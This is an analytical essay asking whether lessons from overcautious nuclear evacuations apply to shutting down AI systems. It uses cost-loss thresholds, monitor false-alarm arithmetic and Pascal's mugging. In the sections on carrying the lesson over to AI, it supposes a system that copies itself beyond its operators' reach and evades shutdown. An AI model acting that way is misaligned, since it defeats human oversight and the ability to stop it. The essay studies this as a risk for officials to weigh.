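# Whether the lesson of overcautious disaster response applies to catastrophic AI risk

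## What the Fukushima and Chernobyl evacuations taught, and what the lesson assumes

A protective action is a measure that officials or operators take to shield people from a hazard, such as evacuating a town, banning contaminated food or shutting down a machine. Protective actions also do harm, because people die in evacuations, lose homes and jobs, and fall ill in temporary housing. After the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, several groups of researchers weighed this harm and concluded that much of the response did more damage than the radiation exposure it prevented would have. Many people draw a general rule from those findings, the overreaction lesson, which is that protective actions often do more harm than the hazard, so officials should take them only if the expected benefits outweigh the harm.

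People disagree about whether this rule holds for artificial intelligence. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control, or comparable harm. One route to it is loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system (one that carries out long tasks without a person approving each step). For example, a system might copy itself onto computers its operators can't reach and keep working after they try to switch it off. An official who suspects something like this may have to choose between shutting down a system that many people rely on and waiting for better evidence. Japanese officials faced a roughly similar choice in March 2011. How similar the two cases are depends on what went wrong in the evacuations and on which features of radiation let researchers conclude this afterwards.

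### Evacuation and relocation

*Flexible Decision Making in the Wake of Large Scale Nuclear Emergencies* (Yumashev and Johnson, 2017) uses "evacuation" for moving people out within minutes, hours or days, while nobody yet knows how bad the release will be, and "relocation" for keeping people away for months or years, once teams have measured the contamination. News reports tend to call both evacuation. The difference matters because officials are largely guessing when they order an evacuation but have a map of the contamination by the time they order a relocation.

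The Fukushima emergency began on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut off the plant's power and three reactors lost their cooling. Over the next few days, the government ordered everyone within 20 km to leave and told people between 20 and 30 km to stay indoors. 復興庁 (2026), Japan's Reconstruction Agency, describes how the zones later changed. In April 2011, the government closed the 20 km circle to entry and extended the evacuation area to places outside it where residents were expected to receive more than 20 millisieverts a year. (The millisievert, or mSv, is a unit of radiation dose; most people receive two or three a year from natural sources.) After the reactors reached a stable cold state in December 2011, the government redrew the zones by dose and barred residents from areas above 50 mSv a year. By March 2020, it had lifted its evacuation orders everywhere except in the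 most contaminated zone.

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year, and about 220,000 more left contaminated districts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine in later years, according to the UN radiation committee's conclusions in World Nuclear Association's *Health Impacts*. The people who left in 1986 never went back, so their evacuation became a relocation.

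### What leaving cost, and what it averted

The clearest harm at Fukushima fell on hospital patients. Callen and McKenna, in *Saving Lives and Preventing Injuries from Unjustified Protective Actions*, count about 50 people who died during or soon after the evacuation of hospitals and nursing homes. They died of cold, dehydration and lack of treatment for illnesses they already had. Shelters had refused to admit them until they were screened and decontaminated, although radioactive dust on a patient's skin or clothes posed no significant danger to anyone. Among elderly people who survived the journey from nursing homes and hospitals, monthly mortality rose from about 1% to 2 or 3% for the first few months, which comes to about 200 deaths in the first year. Callen and McKenna put the total among the elderly at more than 250 and attribute most of these deaths to evacuations before the main release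 of 15 March.

The official count is about nine times higher, at 2,351 disaster-related deaths as of 1 May 2026, according to Fukushima Prefecture's progress report, *ふくしま復興のあゆみ* (福島県, 2026). The count covers people who died from worsening injuries or from illness brought on by the strain of evacuee life, and whose municipality accepted the death as caused by the disaster under the law on condolence payments. The national tally, *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (復興庁, 2026), lists 2,350 such deaths for the prefecture to the end of 2025, 2,112 of them among people aged 66 or over. Callen and McKenna distrust estimates based on such counts, because no comparison of death rates before and after the evacuation supports them.

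They have a point, since a municipal committee can't really know why a frail 85-year-old died two years after leaving home. But loose certification doesn't easily explain the pattern in the national tally. In Fukushima, 939 of the deaths (40%) came more than a year after the disaster. In neighbouring Miyagi, which the tsunami also devastated but which had no nuclear evacuation zone, 24 of 932 (3%) did. About nine in ten of the Fukushima deaths are counted under the twelve municipalities that the prefecture classes as the evacuation area. Long displacement probably killed many more people than the 250, though nobody can say how many.

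The evacuation's health benefits were small. Callen and McKenna estimate that evacuation averted whole-body doses of at most 50 mSv, and relocation at most 20 mSv. Some infants within a few kilometres of the plant avoided much larger thyroid doses, but iodine tablets could have prevented those too. Radiation authorities commonly assume that the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, however small, by about 5% per sievert (1,000 mSv), so 50 mSv would add a quarter of a percentage point to a person's lifetime risk. About 78,000 people lived inside the 20 km zone, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *Government considered evacuating 500,000 after nuclear accident* (2012). If evacuation had spared all of them the full 50 mSv, which is a gross overestimate, it would have prevented about 195 cancer deaths, most of them decades later. Even on assumptions that favour evacuation, its benefits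 were smaller than its harms.

Chernobyl released far more radiation than Fukushima, and 30 workers and firemen died within days or weeks. The Chernobyl Forum (2005), a joint review by UN agencies and the three affected governments, projected up to several thousand eventual cancer deaths among the most exposed people, on top of perhaps 100,000 cancer deaths from other causes in the same group. According to WHO's *Chernobyl*, the review rated mental health damage as the accident's largest public health problem and blamed part of it on poor information. Many survivors believed they would die young. Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management, argues in the University of Bristol's *Evacuating a nuclear disaster area is (usually) a waste of time* that relocation fed this belief, because people who saw their government spend unheard-of sums on them reasonably concluded that they must be very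 ill.

### The J-value

Thomas also developed the J-value (J for "judgement"), a method for deciding when a safety measure is worth its cost. It first converts the radiation dose a person would receive by staying put into lost life expectancy. The average victim of a radiation-induced cancer loses about 20 years, but most exposed people never get such a cancer, so the average loss across a population is far smaller, usually weeks or months.

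The next step is to ask how much income people would give up to avoid that loss. For this Thomas uses a life-quality index, which combines income and life expectancy in one number. A simplified version is

$$L = G^{q}X$$

where G is income per head, X is remaining life expectancy, and q (between 0 and 1) stands for how much people value extra income compared with extra life. Analysts estimate q from the way a population divides its time between work and leisure. A safety measure lowers G, because somebody has to pay for it, and raises X. The most that a person should pay is the sum at which the two effects cancel and L stays where it was:

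$$\Delta G_{max} = \frac{G}{q}\cdot\frac{\Delta X}{X}$$

In an illustrative case, a person has an income of $40,000 a year, 40 years of remaining life and q = 0.2, and a safety measure would extend their life by three months. Three months is 0.625% of 40 years. Dividing by 0.2 gives 3.1% of income, so the most worth spending is $1,250 a year. Thomas's *J-value Guidance on Radiation Risk for Government, Media and Public* defines J as the actual cost divided by this maximum. If J is above 1, the measure costs too much for the life it adds.

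Waddington, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents*, applied the method to both disasters. Using Ukrainian and Belarusian data from the late 1980s and early 1990s, they found that relocation after Chernobyl passed the test only for people who would otherwise have lost nine months or more of life expectancy. Of the roughly 336,000 people who moved, 31,000 met that threshold. Thomas also worked out a more cautious rule, under which a whole settlement moves if one resident in twenty would lose nine months, which raises the number to 72,500. At Fukushima, residents would have lost less than three months by staying, and Waddington and colleagues could not justify the long-term relocation of any of the 160,000 people who left.

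The University of Bristol's *Homes should not be abandoned after a big nuclear accident* describes two partner studies that supported the same conclusion. Mathematicians at Manchester simulated hundreds of reactor accidents and did not find relocation sensible in any of their expected cases. A team at the Open University modelled a severe accident at an imaginary reactor on England's South Downs and expected 620 people to need permanent relocation.

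The worst overreaction at Chernobyl came four years after the accident, so haste doesn't explain it. Everyone who met the nine-month threshold left in 1986. They made up roughly a quarter of that year's evacuees, and the more cautious whole-settlement rule raises the share whose move was justified to about 62%. About 6% of the 1986 group would have lost more than three years of life expectancy by staying, according to Thomas in IFLScience's *Should We Flee Nuclear Disasters?*. Among the 220,000 people who moved under the 1990 programme, nobody met the threshold, and even the 900 most exposed stood to lose only about three months. By the J-value, the Soviet officials' hurried decision in 1986 was partly right, but their 1990 decision was wrong for everyone it moved, even though they had far better measurements by then.

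Kasperski, Kuchinskaya and Josephson disputed the 2017 assessment, and *Reply to Kasperski, Kuchinskaya and Josephson* (2018) answered them. Some objections follow from the method's arithmetic alone. If a radiation cancer shortens its victim's life by 20 years, a population loses three months on average when one person in eighty gets such a cancer and the other seventy-nine lose nothing. Whether a government may leave people to run that risk because the average is low is a moral question that a ratio of costs to benefits doesn't settle. Thomas would answer that the average Londoner loses four and a half months to air pollution and nobody proposes to evacuate London. Another objection concerns income. The most it is "reasonable" to spend rises with G, so a rich country can be justified in spending more than a poor one to avert the same dose.

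Yumashev and Johnson also conclude that governments should use relocation sparingly, but they treat the economic calculation as a first step, after which officials must consider other factors, such as whether the public will accept the result. They report that several decision-makers in European ministries told them privately that money cannot be a constraint in responding to a nuclear accident. The J-value is partly meant to counter that view.

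The more serious limitation for AI is that a good deal of the evidence for the overreaction lesson concerns decisions that officials could have based on measurements. Waddington and colleagues assess only long-term or permanent moves. Yumashev and Johnson leave the first days out of their model because the release and the weather are too uncertain at that stage and officials will probably act as a precaution whatever the real danger. In *What was deadly at Fukushima?*, written for a nuclear industry news site, Grimston (2014) blames the response for the human misery but explicitly exempts the immediate precautionary evacuation.

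Only Callen and McKenna would also have changed the first hours. They would have evacuated only the 6,000 people within 3 km, and only with medical support for those who needed it. They would later have moved about 12,000 more people from places where measurements showed a projected dose above 100 mSv a year. In total, about 18,000 people would have left home, compared with the 140,000 displaced by the actual response.

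### The lesson as an argument

Grimston gives the lesson in its general form when he describes erring on the side of caution in radiation protection as a "dangerous but almost invisible myth". To see whether it applies outside radiation protection, it helps to write down what has to be true for it to work:

1. The harm has a ceiling.
2. The harm does not multiply.
3. Officials can estimate its size from the dose.
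4. The response is costly.
5. Officials can correct mistakes later.

If all five premises hold, officials should run an ex ante cost-benefit test, which compares expected costs and benefits before acting, using what is known at the time. They will often find that a small response is the right one. A bounded hazard is one whose worst plausible harm is limited and can be estimated. The deaths and displacement already described are enough to support the premise that the response is harmful, but the other premises need closer examination.

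Radioactive contamination decays and does not multiply. Iodine-131, the main concern in the first weeks, halves every eight days. In Fukushima City, decay, weather and clean-up reduced the dose rate from 1.91 microsieverts an hour in April 2011 to 0.10 in April 2026. The lesson from the evacuations assumes a hazard that does not grow, and people easily forget this when they apply the lesson elsewhere. Hazards Forum's *Managing the risks and consequences of a large polluting accident*, from the coronavirus pandemic, introduces an article on the J-value findings with the claim that further harsh restrictions would lead to the loss of much more life than they saved in coronavirus cases. Whether or not that was true, next month's infections depend on this month's, so the calculation for a pandemic has to include a growth term that the calculation for a reactor accident can leave out.

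Estimating the harm from the dose worked well after the accidents but rather badly during them. Callen and McKenna warn against relying on dose-projection models in an emergency, because nobody at Chernobyl or Fukushima could predict the timing, size or composition of the release. Experts also disagree about what small doses do. Callen and McKenna would relocate people at 100 mSv a year, while Japan, following international guidance, did so at 20. But these thresholds differ by only a factor of five, and both sides measure the same thing in the same unit.

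The premise that mistakes can be corrected holds for staying too long in a contaminated town. Dose builds up gradually there, so a family that stays a month too long takes an extra month's dose and can then leave. Evacuation has proved much harder to undo. In June 2026, years after the government began lifting its evacuation orders, the share of residents living in their town was 5.1% in Futaba and 12.4% in Okuma, though it had reached 72.2% in Naraha, which reopened in 2015. The deaths of patients during the evacuation could not be undone at all. The case for waiting at Fukushima was that officials could revise a decision to wait much more easily than a decision to evacuate.

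### What officials knew in March 2011

After fifteen years of dose surveys, it is easy to see a limit on the harm from the Fukushima accident. In the first two weeks, officials were considering a much larger disaster than the one that happened.

On 15 March 2011 the minister for national policy, Koichiro Genba, told the Japan Atomic Energy Commission to prepare for losing control of every reactor at the Fukushima plant. The Cabinet Office was drawing up a plan to evacuate everyone within 50 km, about 500,000 people. The Asahi Shimbun reported that, after consulting experts, the government kept its evacuation order at 20 km.

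Prime Minister Naoto Kan also asked the commission's chairman, Shunsuke Kondo, for a worst case. The Japan Times' *Tokyo exodus nuke report's worst scenario* (2012) describes the 20-page report Kondo delivered on 25 March. He assumed that another hydrogen explosion would damage reactor 1 further and release enough radiation to drive every worker off the site. With nobody there, the cooling of reactors 1, 2 and 3 would fail beyond repair, and the spent fuel in reactor 4's storage pool would melt through the pool's concrete walls. Kondo then applied the rules from Chernobyl. Residents would have to leave land with more than 1,480 kilobecquerels of caesium-137 per square metre, which might lie as far as 170 km from the plant. The state would help people who chose to leave land above 555 kilobecquerels, which might lie as far as 250 km away. The wider circle includes Tokyo and its suburbs, with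 35 million people, and Kondo warned that contaminated areas might stay unsafe for "several decades", according to KTAR's *Japan kept silent on worst nuclear crisis scenario*.

Treating Kondo's scenario as a forecast would be a mistake. Kondo said that he had worked from extremes, assuming a constant wind and ignoring the terrain, and that his main aim was to show how the crisis might escalate so that engineers could stop it. In The Japan Times' *Crisis never came close to scenario meriting Tokyo evacuation* (2012), he called the scenario "total fiction". An outside analyst, 飯田 (2011), in *「最悪シナリオ」はどこまで最悪か*, had already judged on 20 March that a catastrophe like Chernobyl would probably not happen and that Tokyo could probably avoid evacuation. The scenario's distances also depend on the Chernobyl relocation rules, so part of the disaster's scale comes from the response Kondo assumed. If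 Waddington and colleagues are right, relocation after Chernobyl went much too far.

But even the reassuring analyst, Tetsunari Iida, warned that the worst case could release orders of magnitude more radioactivity than the plant had released so far, and that the government might have to reconsider its 20 km zone. His warning changes the verdict on the evacuation, because the 50 mSv it averted is the dose from the release that happened. With a release ten times larger, the same generous arithmetic gives 1,950 cancer deaths prevented instead of 195, not counting the difficulty of moving people through heavy fallout. In mid-March nobody could rule out such a release. A fair test of the decision, based on what was known then, would have given that possibility some weight. The result would then have depended on the action threshold, the lowest probability of disaster at which a protective action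 is worth taking.

Callen and McKenna have a good reply to this. They considered the most severe release they think reasonable, much larger than the one at Fukushima, starting about eight hours after core damage and lasting several hours. The dose could endanger the health of about 6,000 people in the first few kilometres. Health concerns would be mainly within 15 km, with scattered patches out to about 30 km, and contaminated food would be a concern beyond 100 km. Even then, they expect no detectable increase in radiation illness among the public if their small evacuation is combined with sheltering, iodine tablets and food restrictions. If they're right, a test using only the information available in March 2011, without hindsight, would have recommended moving far fewer people.

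The reply depends on some four decades of studies of severe reactor accidents, beginning in 1975, and on the fact that a reactor site holds a known amount of fuel. Kondo could write down a worst case for the same reason. His 170 km circle reached more than eight times as far from the plant as the 20 km zone, but it was still an upper limit that he could draw on a map.

### Carrying the lesson over to AI

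The best-known person to argue about AI in this way is the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he calls the precautionary principle an enemy of progress. The principle is roughly that officials should guard against a serious danger before anyone has proved it. He blames it for holding back civil nuclear power, and argues that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI would have prevented. His example is unbuilt power stations rather than evacuated towns, but the reasoning has the same form. Fear of a dramatic hazard leads to precautions that do damage few people count.

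In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay from the same year, Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, because a machine has no wants. If he is right, and if AI in human hands can't do unlimited damage either, AI is a bounded hazard and most of the lesson applies.

The lesson applies to many AI failures. When a chatbot gives bad tax advice or a company's scheduling system breaks down, the harm is limited and people can put most of it right, so withdrawing a useful product across a whole country could easily do more damage than the fault. The lesson is harder to apply to loss of control. A system that has escaped oversight might copy itself, so the harm could multiply. Officials have no unit like the millisievert to relate what they observe about such a system to the damage it will do, and no known stock, like the fuel in a reactor, limits that damage.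 They may also be unable to reverse a decision to wait, if the system uses the time to put itself out of reach. The premise that the response itself does harm carries over most easily, although blocking one account does far less harm than cutting power to a data centre. If even one of these differences is real, the Fukushima figures are no longer evidence for or against a shutdown.

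## How likely a disaster must be before acting is worthwhile

Officials who can't use Fukushima as a guide have to work out how likely the hazard they face must be before they act. Meteorologists have known how to do this since the 1920s, when they began asking how certain a forecast must be to justify spending money to protect a road or an orchard. Much of the disagreement about emergency shutdowns of AI is about which numbers to put into the meteorologists' formula.

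### The cost-loss model

Take a council that decides each winter evening whether to grit its roads. Gritting costs C whether or not ice forms. If the council does nothing and ice forms, accidents and delays cost L. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, arranges the possible results in a table of this kind:

| | Ice forms | No ice |
|---|---|---|
| Council grits | C | C |
| Council does nothing | L | 0 |

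If the probability of ice is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, while gritting always costs C. Over many winters, the council therefore saves money by gritting whenever p is greater than C/L. Richardson cites an estimate of 0.125 for this ratio in road-gritting, so the council should grit whenever the chance of ice is above one in eight. When the chance is only just above that, gritting is still the right decision, even though the council will waste its grit almost seven times in eight.

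Grit gives complete protection in this version, which few protective actions do. Let e be the share of the loss that the action averts. An official who acts then pays C and still loses (1 − e)L if the disaster comes. Acting is cheaper on average when

$$C + p(1-e)L < pL, \quad\text{or}\quad p > p^{*} = \frac{C}{eL}$$

where p* is the action threshold. People easily forget e. If a shutdown comes after an AI system has copied itself to other computers, it may avert 1% of the loss instead of 50%, and the threshold rises fiftyfold however terrible the loss is.

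Low thresholds come from asymmetric loss, a choice in which one kind of mistake costs far more than the other. Acting on a false alarm wastes C. Ignoring a real danger costs eL − C more than acting would have. Acting breaks even when the odds of disaster equal the ratio of these costs:

$$\frac{p^{*}}{1-p^{*}} = \frac{C}{eL-C}$$

If ignoring a real danger does 99 times as much harm as responding to a false alarm, the break-even odds are 1 to 99, so acting is worthwhile when the probability of disaster is above 1%.

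An average over many winters doesn't obviously apply to a disaster that might happen only once. Richardson deals with this by replacing money with utility, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is for the person deciding. People who fear a huge loss more than in proportion to its size will act at a lower probability than the money alone would justify. The formula also needs probabilities that are right on average, so that ice forms on about a fifth of the evenings with a 20% forecast. Forecasters can check this against years of records, but nobody has such records for loss of control, so every probability in the AI examples below is an assumption.

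### A relocation and a shutdown

Relocating Fukushima's residents fails this test by a wide margin. By the J-value, moving was the equivalent of each person losing about nine months of life, while residents would have lost less than three months by staying. C is then 9 and eL is at most 3, so p* is at least 9/3, or 3. Since no probability can exceed 1, relocation would have been a mistake even if everybody had been certain to lose the full three months. The conclusion that relocation was an overreaction therefore doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the probability.

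An AI shutdown could come out very differently. The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose that shutting down a widely used system costs $10 billion, that the loss would be $10 trillion if the system really were out of control, and that the shutdown would avert half of it. Then

$$p^{*} = \frac{\$10\text{ billion}}{0.5 \times \$10\text{ trillion}} = 0.2\%$$

If the shutdown costs $1 trillion instead, the threshold is 20%. Two officials who agree about how dangerous a system is can therefore still disagree about shutting it down, if one expects the shutdown to do a hundred times more damage than the other does.

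Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, complains that when philosophers dismiss AI risk, he usually can't tell whether they think it is negligible or think people should ignore it anyway. Using the formula requires them to say which they mean. Someone who accepts the $10 billion example but still opposes the shutdown must be more than 99.8% sure that the system is under control. In the $1 trillion example, being a little over 80% sure is enough.

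### False alarms

Officials don't observe p directly. They get a warning from a monitor and have to judge how much it means. Suppose that a system is truly dangerous on one day in 10,000, about once in 27 years. A monitor detects 95% of dangerous days and also sounds on 1% of safe ones, which looks impressive. But 10,000 days contain 9,999 safe ones, and the monitor sounds on about 100 of them. The probability of danger, given an alarm, is

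$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.94\%$$

so about 106 alarms sound for every real one. If a shutdown averts $5 trillion when the danger is real, as in the illustration above, then responding to an alarm averts about $47 billion on average. Acting on every alarm pays only while each response costs less than that. The $10 billion shutdown passes, although officials would order nearly four a year and almost all of them would be mistakes. The $1 trillion shutdown fails by a factor of more than twenty.

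Better monitoring changes these results a great deal only if it reduces false alarms. A monitor that caught every dangerous day would raise the break-even cost from $47 billion to about $50 billion. Cutting false alarms from 1% of safe days to 0.1% would raise it to about $430 billion. Adding a second monitor of the same quality would help even more, provided its errors were independent of the first's. If both raised the alarm, the probability of danger would be about 47%, and even the $1 trillion shutdown would be worth ordering. But two monitors that rely on the same signs would tend to make the same mistakes, and the second check takes time.

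Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses the same reasoning to explain why bodies overreact. If fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of such flights will be false alarms and that these are normal, but the 99% figure is true only of noises right at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to be lions, so the overall share of false alarms is lower. Panic attacks, vomiting and coughing are also usually unnecessary but occasionally save a life. Doctors can often suppress them safely, but too much cough medicine after surgery can lead to pneumonia.

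Nesse restricts the smoke detector principle to responses that impose little burden, and people who quote it in favour of precaution tend to leave this out. A smoke detector that flooded the house whenever someone made toast would be badly designed. The principle justifies frequent false alarms about AI only if the response is minor, such as pausing one account for an hour.

Volcanoes offer a more realistic test. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, ran a machine-learning forecaster over old seismic records and compared the cost of acting on every alarm with the cost of never acting. At Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the forecaster would have raised 40 false alarms. Closing the mountain at every alarm would still have cut losses by about 90%, because closing hiking trails is cheap. At Whakaari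 in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, acting on every alarm would have cut losses by about 36%, assuming each false alarm cost $0.5 million.

Ontake's 90% figure is based on a single eruption, so it deserves little weight. The result for Ruapehu, another New Zealand volcano, is more instructive. No eruption killed anyone there during the period studied, and by its end the alarms would have cost more than doing nothing. Ardid and colleagues still judge precaution worthwhile because a minor eruption in the ski season could have killed many people, even though the policy would have looked like an overreaction if judged by its record.

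### Crying wolf

This arithmetic depends on people responding to the hundredth alarm as they did to the first. In Aesop's fable, the villagers stop coming after repeated false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) puts prices on the story. Each alarm costs six villagers an hour's work worth $10 each, or $60 in total, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, or $600. C/L is therefore 0.1, and the boy should shout once the chance of a wolf reaches 10%.

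Roulston and Smith then suppose that people obey warnings less often when the warning threshold is low. In their simplest version, the share of people who obey equals the threshold, so a tenth of people obey if warnings are issued at a 10% chance of disaster. If every forecast probability is equally common, the best threshold is about 58%, even when acting costs almost nothing. The UK Met Office was using a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather. An official who applied this result to AI would not issue a warning until disaster was more likely than not.

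But the result depends on confident forecasts being common. When they are rare and people have little tolerance for false alarms, raising the threshold reduces the average cost by less than 5%, because warnings are hardly ever confident enough to convince anyone. AI is closer to this case, since a monitor may never give anyone 60% confidence before the damage is done.

It is unclear whether real people behave like the villagers. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or otherwise protect themselves. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) examined casualty records and, according to Trainor and colleagues, linked high false-alarm ratios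 to a 29 to 40% rise in casualties. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether they took protective action.

In the data that Trainor and colleagues collected, about 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and their ratings did not follow the actual frequency once other factors were controlled for. If people don't notice false alarms, it's hard to see how the alarms discourage them from sheltering. Some other difference between the counties may explain the result.

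Experiments suggest more clearly that false alarms make people respond less readily, though the effect may be limited. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received a false alarm were slower to move over at the next warning, but two false alarms slowed them no more than one. In October 2024, an automatic system mistook a planned military explosion for an earthquake and sent a false alert to more than a million Israelis. For *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026) surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards and found most still willing to follow the guidance. But that survey followed a single false alarm. In Carnation, Washington, where a siren has gone off wrongly many times, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

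How officials word a warning seems to matter. LeClerc and Joslyn, psychologists at the University of Washington, found that false alarms reduced compliance but that warnings worked best when they included a probability, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. An official who announces a 1% chance of disaster hasn't given a false alarm if nothing happens. None of these studies concerns the engineers and ministers who would have to carry out an AI shutdown. They have more time to check a warning than a family in a tornado's path, but also more power to disconnect the alarm if repeated false warnings embarrass them.

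### The paralysis objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a more basic objection to precaution. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he criticizes the strong form of the precautionary principle, under which governments must regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He objects to it because it forbids every option, not because it is too cautious. Regulation carries risks of its own, so the principle forbids that too. Strict drug testing keeps dangerous medicines from patients but also delays medicines that would have saved lives. A ban on nuclear power means burning more coal.

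The expense of a precaution can itself cause deaths. A proposed US limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved more than 100 lives a year or as few as six. Some researchers estimate that regulation causes one death for every $7 million it costs, by making people poorer, so the limit might also have killed about 30 people a year. Sunstein stresses that economists dispute these estimates, which run up to $50 million per death. A study he considers careful estimates $15 million per death. At that rate, a $1 trillion shutdown of an AI system would cause about 67,000 deaths.

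Sunstein is right about the strong principle, since an official who applied it to AI would have to ban both running the system and shutting it down. The threshold rule avoids this objection because it includes C, the cost of acting. Sunstein himself accepts a version of precaution that gives "low-probability catastrophes" careful attention and weighs the risks on each side. Philosophers who defend precaution have also moved away from the strong principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, David Resnik asks only for reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, and counts cost-effectiveness as part of being reasonable. Per Sandin answers that a cautious person wouldn't choose a self-defeating precaution, which is true but doesn't help an official who can't tell which precautions are self-defeating.

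Weighing both sides becomes harder when the response could itself be a catastrophe. Cutting power to computers that run hospitals and water supplies might kill far more people than Fukushima's hospital evacuations did. Suppose that the response has a probability r of causing a separate disaster of size D. The threshold becomes

$$p^{*} = \frac{C + rD}{eL}$$

In the $10 billion illustration, a 1% chance that the shutdown causes a disaster as large as the one it is meant to prevent raises the threshold from 0.2% to 2.2%. If that chance reaches 50%, the threshold passes 100% and the shutdown is never justified, just as relocation was not. An argument for shutting down a system is therefore incomplete if it covers only the danger of leaving the system on, even when that danger is grave.

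Officials need not be paralyzed, because they rarely have only one possible response. A smaller measure might cost $100 million and avert a tenth of the $10 trillion loss, which would make it worthwhile at any probability of disaster above 0.01%. If the probability is 0.1%, officials should leave the system running and take the smaller measure. Sunstein's objection rules out choosing the most drastic response simply because the feared outcome is the most drastic.

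### Pascal's mugging

A well-known weakness of multiplying probability by loss is that large enough stakes can justify acting on a tiny probability. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed robber asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and puts the chance that the robber will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. Under the threshold formula, he should pay if the chance is above one in 1,000 quadrillion. His estimate is a hundred times higher than that, so he hands over the wallet. If he had been more sceptical, the robber could have promised more. Yudkowsky, who named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), traced it to the fact that a few symbols can describe an unimaginably large number, so a promise can grow much faster than its probability shrinks.

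The same thing can happen with AI. Ardid and colleagues give $12.5 million as an American benchmark for the value of one life. At that value, the deaths of eight billion people would be a $100 quadrillion loss, and the probability needed to justify a $10 billion shutdown that averts half the loss drops to one in five million. Nobody can tell whether the probability of an AI catastrophe next month is one in five million or one in five billion. Anyone with a frightening enough story could then get a system shut down without evidence, because L is so large.

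Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, shows why the common reply that AI catastrophe isn't improbable is not enough. He imagines that God will toss a coin to send everyone to heaven or hell, and that a stranger offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. Hell has a 50% chance, but paying is still silly, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. Whether acting is worthwhile depends on the chance that it makes the difference, which in the formula is p multiplied by e. Thornley thinks this chance is high enough to justify working on AI safety. It should be higher still for an official who can order a shutdown, so long as the system hasn't already escaped.

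Acting on a small probability isn't unreasonable in itself, either. Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, points out that pilots train for jet engine failure even though it happens only about once in 400,000 flight hours. He suggests that Pascal's mugging isn't a concern for risks above one in a million. The 0.2% threshold in the earlier illustration is 2,000 times higher than that. A commenter on Lewis's post adds that the real problem is probabilities that people have more or less made up. Pascal's figure was invented in this way, unlike the engine failure rate, which comes from counting actual failures.

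Another commenter suggests that officials ignore an argument for an action if it supports the opposite action equally well. Pascal has no more reason to expect happy days from paying the robber than from refusing him. Engineers who have watched a system copy itself to an outside computer have a reason to think that a shutdown will help more than it hurts. Officials with only a vague fear that some future system may misbehave have much less reason to think so, since a shutdown today could just as easily drive the work somewhere less careful.

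These replies deal with the crude cases but leave a harder one. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint of beer and appeals to realistic beliefs about how everyday actions could have an infinitesimal chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the natural response, ignoring every probability below some cut-off, is a kind of timidity that has serious problems, as does the recklessness of chasing any chance of a big enough prize.

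Whether a risk falls below a cut-off also depends on how people divide it up. Lewis estimates that crossing a British road without looking adds a risk of injury of about eight in a million each time, so anyone who ignored risks below one in 100,000 would never look. They would also ignore an AI system with just under a one in 100,000 chance of causing disaster each day, even though it would have about a 3.6% chance of causing one within ten years.

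## Cost-benefit tests when the loss has no known ceiling

The shutdown examples so far assumed a loss of $10 trillion, or $100 quadrillion if everybody dies. An official defending a real shutdown order would need a better figure, and for AI there may not be one. Since 2009, economists have argued about whether a cost-benefit test still works when nobody can put an upper limit on the loss. A few have applied the test to AI anyway, and the highest chance of extinction they find worth accepting in return for faster growth ranges from one in 87,000 to 45%, depending on their assumptions.

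### Tests already in use

Radiation protection has for decades had a cost-benefit test that officials apply before acting. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most governments follow, calls it justification. Under its 2007 recommendations, any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm, counting deaths on evacuation buses as well as cancers. Officials then adjust a justified action to keep doses as low as reasonably possible, given its economic and social costs. For emergencies, the commission advises a target between 20 and 100 mSv, and Japan chose the bottom of that range.

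When Callen and McKenna call the Fukushima evacuations unjustified, they apply a rule that Japanese officials already had. The officials' difficulty was that they had only a few hours to estimate the harms and benefits of evacuating.

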